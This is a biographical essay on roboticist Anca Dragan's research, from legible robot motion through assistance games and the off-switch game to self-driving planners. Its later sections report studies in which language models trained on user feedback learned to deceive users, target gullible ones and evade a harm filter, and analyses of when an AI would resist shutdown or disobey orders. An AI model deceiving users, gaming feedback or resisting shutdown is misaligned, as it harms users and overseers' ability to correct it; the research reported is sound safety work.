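# Anca Dragan: from robot motion at Carnegie Mellon to AI safety at Google DeepMind

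## Education and doctoral research on readable robot motion

Anca Dragan is a computer scientist who works on robots and other AI systems that have to act around people and on their behalf. She finished a PhD in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 and joined the faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, the same year. There she founded InterACT, a human-robot interaction laboratory. According to *Anca Dragan*, an undated biography from her years as an assistant professor, she also helped found Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's joint AI laboratory, and became a co-principal investigator at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). She advised the prediction and planning team at Waymo, a self-driving car company. In 2024 she became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company.

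Throughout these jobs, Dragan has asked what a machine should optimize, whereas much of AI research concerns how it can find good solutions quickly and reliably. In a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), she traced her question back to graduate school, and her doctoral work does contain an early form of it.

### From mathematics to robotics

In *Dynamical Systems* (Craig, Chari and colleagues, 2017), an interview for a Berkeley student journal, Dragan said that in middle school she loved proving things but also wanted to see mathematics have tangible effects, and computer science offered both. She expected to become a programmer or software engineer until, in high school, she came across a book on artificial intelligence by Stuart Russell. Inventing algorithms for unsolved problems appealed to her more than implementing existing ones. She tells the same story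 in the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Anca Dragan*, where the book is the AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell later became her colleague and co-author at Berkeley.

She left Romania to study computer science at Jacobs University Bremen, in Germany, and credits Michael Kohlhase and Herbert Jaeger there with giving her a taste for AI. For her PhD she joined Siddhartha Srinivasa's Personal Robotics Lab at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. In her acknowledgments she thanks him for taking a chance on a first-year student who did not know what a Jacobian was (the matrix that converts the speeds of a robot arm's joints into the speed of its hand). She said in an interview that robotics attracted her because she could see the outcome of an algorithm moving in front of her. Srinivasa chaired the committee for her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, which she completed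 in June 2015.

### Trajectories, costs and rewards

A trajectory is the path that a robot or car follows over time. For a robot arm, it specifies the angle of every joint at every moment. A cost function is a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and planning software searches for a trajectory with a low number. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so higher numbers are better.

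Anything the formula leaves out has no influence on the search. Suppose an arm has to bring someone a cup of coffee, and its cost function counts only the length of the path. A trajectory that turns the cup upside down then scores as well as an equally long one that keeps it level. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, without harmful side effects. In the coffee example, solving it means finding the term missing from the cost function.

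Most motion planners of the time aimed for what Dragan calls functional motion, which reaches the goal without hitting anything. One common method grows a random tree of collision-free arm positions until a branch connects to the goal. The resulting path may twist and double back. This does little harm when the robot works alone, but it makes the arm harder to read for a person nearby who is trying to predict its next move.

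### Predictable and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early and correctly from the movement.

A robot that moves as expected does not always make its intentions clear, though many roboticists had assumed it did. In the longer journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) write that expected motion is clear when only one goal could explain it, but not when two bottles stand side by side. A direct reach for the right-hand bottle begins much like a direct reach for the left-hand one, so the observer learns little from it. An arm that first swings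 out to the right is less expected but easier to read. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting: people write carefully for others, but their friends would not expect such careful handwriting in a private diary.

The mathematics starts from the principle of rational action in psychology, which is that people tend to see a movement as an efficient way of reaching a goal. Experiments with infants suggest that this tendency begins early. Dragan and Srinivasa expressed efficiency as a cost function C, which represents whatever the observer expects the robot to minimize. The most predictable trajectory is the one that minimizes C. For reaching across a table, they used half the integral of the squared velocity, which is lower for smooth movements straight to the target.

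Legibility takes more work. An observer has seen the arm move from its start to some point along the way. How probable is each possible goal? Bayes' rule makes the answer proportional to two factors multiplied together: the prior probability of the goal, and the probability of seeing this piece of path if that were the goal. For the second factor, Dragan and Srinivasa compare all the trajectories to the goal that begin with the observed piece against all the trajectories to the goal from the start. Each trajectory counts with weight exp(−cost), so a wasteful one is exponentially less probable but never impossible. Nobody can add up every possible path of an arm with many joints, so they approximate each sum using the cheapest path in it. This leaves:

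P(goal | path so far) ∝ [exp(−(cost so far + least cost still to go)) / exp(−(least cost from the start))] × P(goal)

A goal is probable, in other words, when the path so far looks like part of an efficient way to get there. The legibility score averages the probability of the robot's true goal over the whole movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t), for instance the time remaining, is larger at the beginning because almost any motion makes the goal clear by the end.

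A small example shows what the legibility score favors. The cost is path length, as it was when Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020) built the score into their own planner in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*. Two equally likely goals, A and B, each lie 6 units from the start, and the robot's goal is A.

After 2 units on the straight path, A is 4 units away and B is 5. The weight for A is exp(−(2 + 4)) / exp(−6), which equals 1. The weight for B is exp(−(2 + 5)) / exp(−6), or about 0.37. The probability of A is therefore 1 / 1.37, or about 0.73.

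If the robot veers away from B, then after 2.2 units it is 4.1 from A and 5.9 from B. The weights are exp(−0.3), about 0.74, and exp(−2.1), about 0.12, so the probability of A is about 0.86. The total path is at least 6.3 units instead of 6, so the robot gives up about 5 percent in efficiency for a clearer signal.

The cost so far appears in both weights and cancels out. When the goals are equally far from the start, the score depends only on the gap between the remaining distances, which is 1 unit on the straight path and 1.8 on the detour. The score therefore does not penalize detours, and an optimizer will keep widening them as long as the gap grows. Dragan and Srinivasa met this problem in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), when they moved from scoring trajectories to producing them. Their algorithm starts with an ordinary trajectory and improves its legibility in small steps. They had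 to limit how unpredictable the result may become, and they call this limit a trust region. In their studies with novice users, legibility rose significantly within the limit. Beyond it, the motion confused viewers, who grew less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

The robot's exaggerated swing to one side came out of the optimization without anyone programming it, although Dragan points out in her thesis that exaggeration is also one of Disney's twelve principles of animation. She extended the same approach to pointing gestures and to deliberately deceptive motion. In the work closest to her later research, she reversed the approach so that a robot could infer what a person was trying to do from their movements and help.

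### Tests with people

In the 2013 experiment, participants watched online videos in which a simulated point, a human, or HERB, Carnegie Mellon's two-armed mobile robot, reached toward one of two objects. The results supported the central claim that predictability and legibility can conflict in practice as well as in theory. Viewers could infer the goal sooner from motion with a higher legibility score.

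People also differed in how they expected HERB to move, so no single C could describe every observer's expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa called finding the right C for each observer a key challenge. In her thesis, Dragan tried two approaches. In the first, the robot learns the cost function from the observer's own demonstrations. This becomes intractable for arms with many joints, so for those she adapted individual demonstrations instead. In the second, people watch the robot until their expectations shift toward the way it moves. The first approach matters more for what came later, because it treats the cost function as a fact about a person that the robot has to discover rather than something an engineer picks.

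*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, tested whether legible motion helps people get work done, which videos cannot show. Eighteen people worked beside the robot in a mock coffee shop. The robot reached for a colored cup, and the participant gathered the tea ingredients that went with that color. Every participant filled four orders with each of three kinds of motion: functional, predictable and legible. The third order was the main test because its cups stood close together and far from the robot, which made a direct reach ambiguous.

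On that order, participants identified the correct cup 33 percent faster with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. Functional motion did much worse than both. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory implies.

Despite the time saved, total task time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = .27). Video recordings showed some participants guessing the cup early, then hesitating and looking back at the robot to check, which may explain the result.

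Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible robot overall, but ratings of trust, fluency and capability did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Dragan writes in the thesis that users trust a legible robot more and think it more capable. The experiment supports this only in comparison with functional motion, which was a weak baseline because the researchers had generated several functional paths and deliberately used the least legible one.

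Surprisingly, participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and some said the direct reach had at first headed for the other cup, which it had not. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalizing, treating the motion that had helped them as the one they would have expected. They ran an online follow-up in which 16 people judged only which motion matched their expectation, without having to guess a goal. About 70 percent of the choices went to the predictable motion. This suggests that asking people after a shared task what they had expected is an unreliable way to find C.

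### Limits and later use

The original formula assumes an observer who sees the robot's exact position at every moment. But a swing to the right that is obvious to someone sitting opposite the robot is barely visible to someone beside it. In 2016 Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa dropped the assumption in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*. They projected the trajectory and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees and computed the cost there. For an observer at the side, the best exaggeration was upward. They also modeled obstacles that hide part of the movement, so that the planner puts the extra distance into the stretches the observer can see. In their user studies, both changes made motion significantly more legible than planning for an all-seeing observer.

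Other researchers had meanwhile proposed their own measures of legibility, usually testing each one on trajectories generated using that measure. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten measures on hand-designed trajectories. They stopped videos of a robot arm partway, asked 640 people to guess the target, and checked how well each measure's scores correlated with the share of correct guesses. Most correlations were only moderate, around 0.5. Of the measures they recommend for general use, the best overall came from Bodden and colleagues and scores the direction in which the robot's hand is moving. Another measure correlated better, but it requires asking people to guess, which a formula is largely meant to avoid.

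Dragan's measure did worst in a second test, with 102 people and a simulated arm filmed from three angles. Its scores correlated negatively with people's success. Wallkotter and colleagues nevertheless call the measure "on par" with the others, which is generous for this test. The test contained only two trajectories, so the sign of the correlation depended on which one a measure scored higher. Dragan's measure wrongly scored the straight one higher, but two trajectories are too few to reject a measure.

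Clutter looks like the more serious problem. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch Baxter robots reach for one of 5 objects in a row or one of 20 crowded together. They tested Bodden's planner and one of their own, but not Dragan's. With both planners, people guessed the target significantly less accurately in the clutter. Their own planner, which steers the hand away from objects other than the target, did better than Bodden's in the clutter and about as well on the tidy table. Dragan's method would probably have the same difficulty with clutter. In the example with A and B, the robot can veer away from B because nothing stands on the other side. If other objects surrounded A, every move away from one would be a move toward another.

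In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how legible motion affects the feedback people give a robot. Sixty people supervised an arm that placed colored shapes in matching holes, and pushed it onto the right course when they thought it was about to fail. The arm moved legibly, predictably or misleadingly, and it was on course to succeed in either 25 or 75 percent of trials. Legibility did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether the arm needed correcting, but competence did. People failed to correct about 11 percent of the less competent robot's impending mistakes, compared with 3 percent of the more competent robot's, perhaps because they held the more competent robot to a higher standard.

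The study had only ten people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit of legibility. Legible motion also had a possible drawback. When people pushed harder on the arm, they generally placed the shape more precisely, but for the error-prone robot this link was weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that designers consider predictable motion if they want people to correct such a robot precisely.

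## Berkeley, the InterACT lab and learning what people want

Dragan started at Berkeley in 2015 as an assistant professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, and later became an associate professor. In her biography, *Anca Dragan*, she describes InterACT's subject as algorithms that account for the people a robot works with, not only what the robot does in isolation. The lab applied them to assistive robots, manufacturing and autonomous cars, and drew on cognitive science and control theory. She also joined BAIR's steering committee.

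Her colleagues at CHAI included Russell and Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley specialist in robot learning. She told Craig and colleagues that the difficulty of writing objectives for robots drew her to the center, and that this difficulty causes more trouble as AI systems get better at optimizing those objectives.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists several researchers who trained with Dragan. She, Abbeel and Russell advised the PhD of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who became an assistant professor at MIT. She and Russell supervised the PhD of Lawrence Chan, who went to METR, an organization that evaluates large AI models. They also mentored Erdem Biyik, a postdoctoral researcher who took a faculty post at the University of Southern California. Jaime Fernandez Fisac, later at Princeton, worked on assistance games with guidance from Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths.

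According to a longer version of *Anca Dragan*, her awards include a Sloan Fellowship, the National Science Foundation's CAREER award, the Okawa award and a place on MIT Technology Review's list of 35 Innovators Under 35. She also holds the US government's Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE).

### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain a person's actions. The reasoning resembles that of the legibility formula. A reward function is probable if the person's actions would earn a lot of reward under it. A robot could watch people, infer their reward function this way and then optimize it.

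In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in this plan. A robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would with no robot watching, and acting that way makes them poor teachers. For example, someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is.

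Their alternative is the assistance game, whose two players, a person and a robot, both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. Both players receive the same reward, so the robot gets a reward for coffee only if the person wants it.

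In one of their examples, a person makes some office supplies, then a robot makes more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person can make two items in any mix, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, and the true value is 0.52. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. If the robot assumed the person was only maximizing the value of those two items, it would conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the person's items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

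As in legible motion, one side gives up some efficiency to inform the other, but here the person informs the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a general reason why passive watching falls short. If the best action for one goal is also among the best actions for another, seeing it cannot make the robot certain of the goal, even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the single best action for the first ties for best with one other action under the second. Seeing that action raises the probability of the first goal from 1/2 to only 2/3.

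Solving an assistance game means finding the best pair of strategies, as if the players could coordinate before the person learns θ. Real people and robots cannot coordinate this way, and the computation is heavy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can choose its actions using just the current state and its beliefs about θ, which makes the problem exponentially easier. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed another exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

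### A written reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function is also a person doing something, so a robot can interpret the formula as it would any other behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers have a particular training environment in mind and tend to choose a formula that works well there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward that the written one earns in training)

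The number β is higher for a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote. If two reward functions would produce the same behavior in training, the written formula gives the robot no reason to prefer either, even if the designer wrote one of them.

The experiment took place on a simulated grid. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the designer forgets about lava. The test map is 5 percent lava. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight through the lava.

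With inverse reward design, the robot can infer that its training gave no evidence about lava, because a weight of −10, 0 or +10 on lava would have produced the same behavior on a map without any. The robot samples several reward functions that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and it still avoided the lava when the designer's formula used those numbers directly. Both this robot and the one that took the formula literally did worse when the formula relied on a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

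Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case would also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. They suggest that it should ask the designer instead. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the written rewards themselves instead of using human designers, so the results show that the inference works when designers make the kind of mistake the model assumes. Real designers may make systematic mistakes that the model does not cover.

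### The off-switch game

A robot with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether making the robot uncertain about its goal could remove that reason.

Their game is an assistance game with a single decision. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. Suppose the person knows whether the plan is worth +10 or −10 to them, while the robot only believes that +10 has probability 0.6 and −10 has probability 0.4.

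- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad.

The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. It gains 4 more than it would by acting, because the person prevents a loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

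But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. Waiting beats acting only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the plan is bad. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the plan is probably good, it should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

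A robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan would thus defer only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the person might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result and think a robot is sometimes right not to defer, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

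Designers could make the robot very unsure of what the person wants, but this works only up to a point. A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is also less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what the person wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

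### Obedience and wrong models

Programming a robot to obey every order would avoid these calculations. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) compares such a robot with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on them. If the person is not perfectly rational and the robot's model is right, the second robot does better. To do so, it must sometimes disobey, because a robot that always obeys can never improve on its orders.

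They also simulated robots with incorrect models. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features still does better than a blindly obedient one, and it obeys more than it would with a correct model. If the model omits something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too much and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots models with too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

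In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued that this left the main danger in place. In Carey's example, a risky action scores 2 − 52θ points, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action scores 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that flips the sign, so it calculates the risky action's score as 2 + 52θ and takes that action whatever the person orders. In 5 percent of games, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the robot loses 50 points, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. No outcome scores more than 2, so the expected score is negative however well the person plays.

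An off switch does not help here, because the faulty robot understands the order to shut down but still expects more value from continuing. If the designers hard-wire it to obey the switch, the expected value rises to 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch.

The test that Milli and colleagues propose would catch some errors of this kind. Carey replies that a system protected against some modeling errors is still exposed to the others, and that a shutdown button is meant to work when every other safeguard has failed. Carey seems right that the off switch should work regardless of what the robot believes, though the off-switch theorem is still a good reason to build uncertainty into the robot.

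A later objection came from within CHAI and does not need a faulty robot or an irrational person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

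| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, although both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake. More surprisingly, Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. The AI systems that people most need to be able to switch off may well know much that their users don't, so this limitation matters more as the systems improve.

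### Training language models on user feedback

InterACT later extended this work from robots to chatbots. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, lists aligning large language models, recommendation systems, robots and cars among the lab's core problems. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce answers that people rate highly. The rating takes the place of θ, and a model can earn high ratings without helping anyone.

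*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which Dragan co-authored, studied manipulation and deception in language models trained on user feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and tested it in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel booking, advice about risky actions, and political questions. They divided these into 28 sub-settings with 128,000 opening prompts. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model toward replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

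Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users gullible enough to reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), it scored the same as before training.

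Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking setting it led the model being trained to switch from lying about failed bookings to trying to talk users out of their trips, which was harder for the filter to detect.

Williams and colleagues ran all of these experiments with simulated users they had set up to reward bad behavior, and they call the feedback in the risky-advice setting unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what a model will learn if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. The researchers cite evidence from real people in a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

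A few months later, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. In a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The case fits the lab's warning, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change caused the flattery.

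Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from human ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that training on human feedback makes it worse, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that people's preferences are not at fault. There may be several causes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper which found that training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

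The lab's alternative is to return to assistance games, in which a rating is only evidence of what the person wants. Until recently, these games were far too small for this, usually with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In this game, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an AI assistant has to help without seeing the plan.

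A standard learning algorithm failed at this. The untrained assistant placed mostly wrong blocks, which lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which blocks belong in the finished house, and another predicts the person's next move. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

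Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate that expert. The imitator was a weak comparison because it had only about nine recorded games of the expert to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to a game where most actions are small movements.

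They propose training chatbots in a similar way. A simulated user would have a task that the chatbot could not see. At the end of the conversation, a second language model would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task, so fooling the user would earn no reward. This judge would have an advantage over the filters that Williams and colleagues tried because it would have access to the user's task and would therefore count talking someone out of booking a flight as a failure. The method suits bookings and code better than therapy, where people often do not know what they want at the start, so whoever writes the task description has to guess.

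## Driving research and work for Waymo

A self-driving car has to plan around other drivers whose goals it doesn't share, whereas the person in an assistance game wants the robot to succeed. Dragan worked on this problem at Berkeley with Dorsa Sadigh, then a PhD student, and Sadigh's advisers, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia.

Self-driving cars had traditionally treated nearby cars as moving obstacles, predicting where each would go and staying out of its way. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) call the resulting behavior physically safe but defensive and opaque. The predictions don't account for how other drivers react to the self-driving car, so in dense traffic it may never find a large enough gap. In a 2019 Waymo interview, *Why Some Give and Take Could Help Self-Driving Cars Negotiate*, Dragan said that cars planning this way "end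 up getting stuck a lot". A car that expects others to brake when it starts to merge can create the gap it needs.

### Planning around a driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built this expectation into the planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They first recorded people in a driving simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function that explained how those people drove. This function scores factors such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars.

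The car then uses this reward function to predict how a driver would respond to each plan it considers. Let x₀ be the current positions and speeds, u_R the car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and u_H the driver's. R_H is the driver's reward and R_R the car's. The driver's predicted response is

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

and the car chooses

u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

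The first line finds the driver's best response to a given plan. The second finds the plan that scores best for the car when the driver responds that way.

Suppose the car scores 5 for merging ahead of another driver who brakes, −100 for a collision, and 0 for waiting. The driver loses 1 by braking and 100 in a collision. A planner that treats the driver's speed as fixed predicts a collision, so the car waits. The nested planner calculates that the driver would brake to lose 1 rather than 100, so the car merges.

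A fuller model would treat the car and the driver as players in a game, each trying to influence the other. In her 2017 dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh gives two reasons for avoiding this: no known method could solve such a game for continuous motion, and people do not solve games in everyday tasks "when they are not playing chess". Her simpler model assumes that the driver knows the car's plan and merely reacts to it. This assumption is more plausible because the car plans only a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

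The planner improves a plan by small adjustments, so it needs to know how much each one would change the driver's response. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it has to remain zero when the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

For example, suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 meters per second but also to match the speed u of the car ahead, so that R_H = −(v − 30)² − (v − u)², where v is the driver's speed. The second derivative with respect to v is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the formula gives 1/2, which means that the driver slows by half a meter per second whenever the car ahead slows by 1 meter per second.

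### Tests in a simulator

Ten licensed drivers tested the planner using a steering wheel, pedals and a screen that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the self-driving car's reward covered only its own speed and safety. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term for something they wanted the human driver to do.

When the added term penalized the human's speed, the car merged in front and people slowed down (p < .0001). When it rewarded moving the human to the left or right, the car blocked two lanes and people moved to the third. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly so that the person would go first, and significantly more people did so than in the control condition (p < .0001). The reversing came out of the optimization without anyone programming it as a signal, like the exaggerated reach of Dragan's legible robot arm.

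The experiment shows that a car can influence people when it is programmed to, but not that this improves traffic flow. Participants moved in the direction the model predicted, though they did not match it exactly. The researchers also ran simulations in which the car's only goal was to make progress. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the car merging behind the human driver when it treats the driver as an obstacle, and ahead when it anticipates that the driver will brake. Sadigh acknowledges that the simulator was simple and that drivers differ, but considers it a bigger limitation that the method handled only one human driver at a time.

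### Drivers who do not yield

In the merging example, cutting in is worthwhile only if the other driver brakes more than about 95 percent of the time, but the planner treats braking as certain. Dragan and several of her co-authors examined this weakness two years later in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018). They point out that the original model makes the human a pure follower who knows the car's plan in advance and accommodates it.

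In one of their simulations, the car started behind a human driver in the next lane and had to merge in front. When the planner used the derivative from the 2016 method, the car cut in before it had finished passing, and the two collided. In another, the car came up behind a driver holding a steady 24 meters per second. Its planner, which looked two seconds ahead, kept predicting that the driver would accelerate out of the way, and the car then had to brake abruptly.

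Their remedy uses two planners. A long-range planner looks five seconds ahead using simplified physics, and models how the car and the driver react to each other every half second. A short-range planner works out the exact steering and acceleration for the next half second, and adds the long-range planner's estimate of how good the resulting position will be. The long-range planner also no longer assumes that people respond perfectly. It treats worse responses as exponentially less probable, much as the legibility formula does with inefficient paths.

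A separate setting controls how much the car relies on this model of the driver. At a setting of 1 the car overtook, and below 0.3 it stayed behind. The new planner completed merges that the short-range planner could not complete alone, but Fisac and colleagues tested it only on simulated drivers.

### Probing a driver's style

A single reward function cannot describe both a driver who gladly makes room and one who never brakes. In the Waymo interview, Dragan said the team first tried to infer each driver's style by watching. This failed because many drivers behave alike when just driving forward.

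In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues therefore had the car provoke a reaction. The car starts with a probability for each driving style and updates it with Bayes' rule after each of the driver's actions. Its reward also includes the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the car is about the driver's style. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and both kinds would keep going while the car stays in its lane. The car then learns nothing by staying there. Suppose also that if the car nudges toward the driver's lane, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the driver slows down, the probability that they are attentive rises to 0.82, and if they don't, it falls to 0.11. On average, the nudge removes about 0.4 of the original 1 bit of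 uncertainty.

The planner produced such nudges by itself, and it also braked in front of a driver and inched into an intersection. In a simulator study, eight people either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone, and the car identified whether they were distracted more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. The car's reward still included avoiding collisions, so it backed off when the driver seemed distracted.

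Braking in front of someone who is looking at a phone is risky on a real road, and Sadigh and colleagues write that safe exploration will be crucial. They had not tested whether people accept being probed, and they note that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. The car also had only two driver styles to choose between, and the researchers had created the distracted one by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions in their general driver model.

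### Courtesy

A car that predicts people better can still take advantage of cautious ones. Fisac and colleagues built a planner that found a strategy they call "tailgating," in which it drove up behind a human driver to give the driver a reason to change lanes. They point out that a car's aggressiveness depends on the objective its designers give it, which can include the comfort and safety of others. But a badly chosen objective does more harm when the planner can influence people.

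In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), Sun, Zhan and colleagues, including Dragan, proposed giving self-driving cars a penalty for inconveniencing the other driver. They found that this penalty also helps explain recorded human driving. Designers still have to decide how much weight to give it, and Sun, Zhan and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars should perhaps be more courteous than human drivers are now.

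### Dragan's role at Waymo

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Dragan said in an interview with the company that it called her while she was working at Berkeley, and she replied that she already had a full-time job but might be able to consult part-time. She liked that Waymo's cars could already detect objects well, so the remaining problems included the subtle ones she studied, such as how cars negotiate with people.

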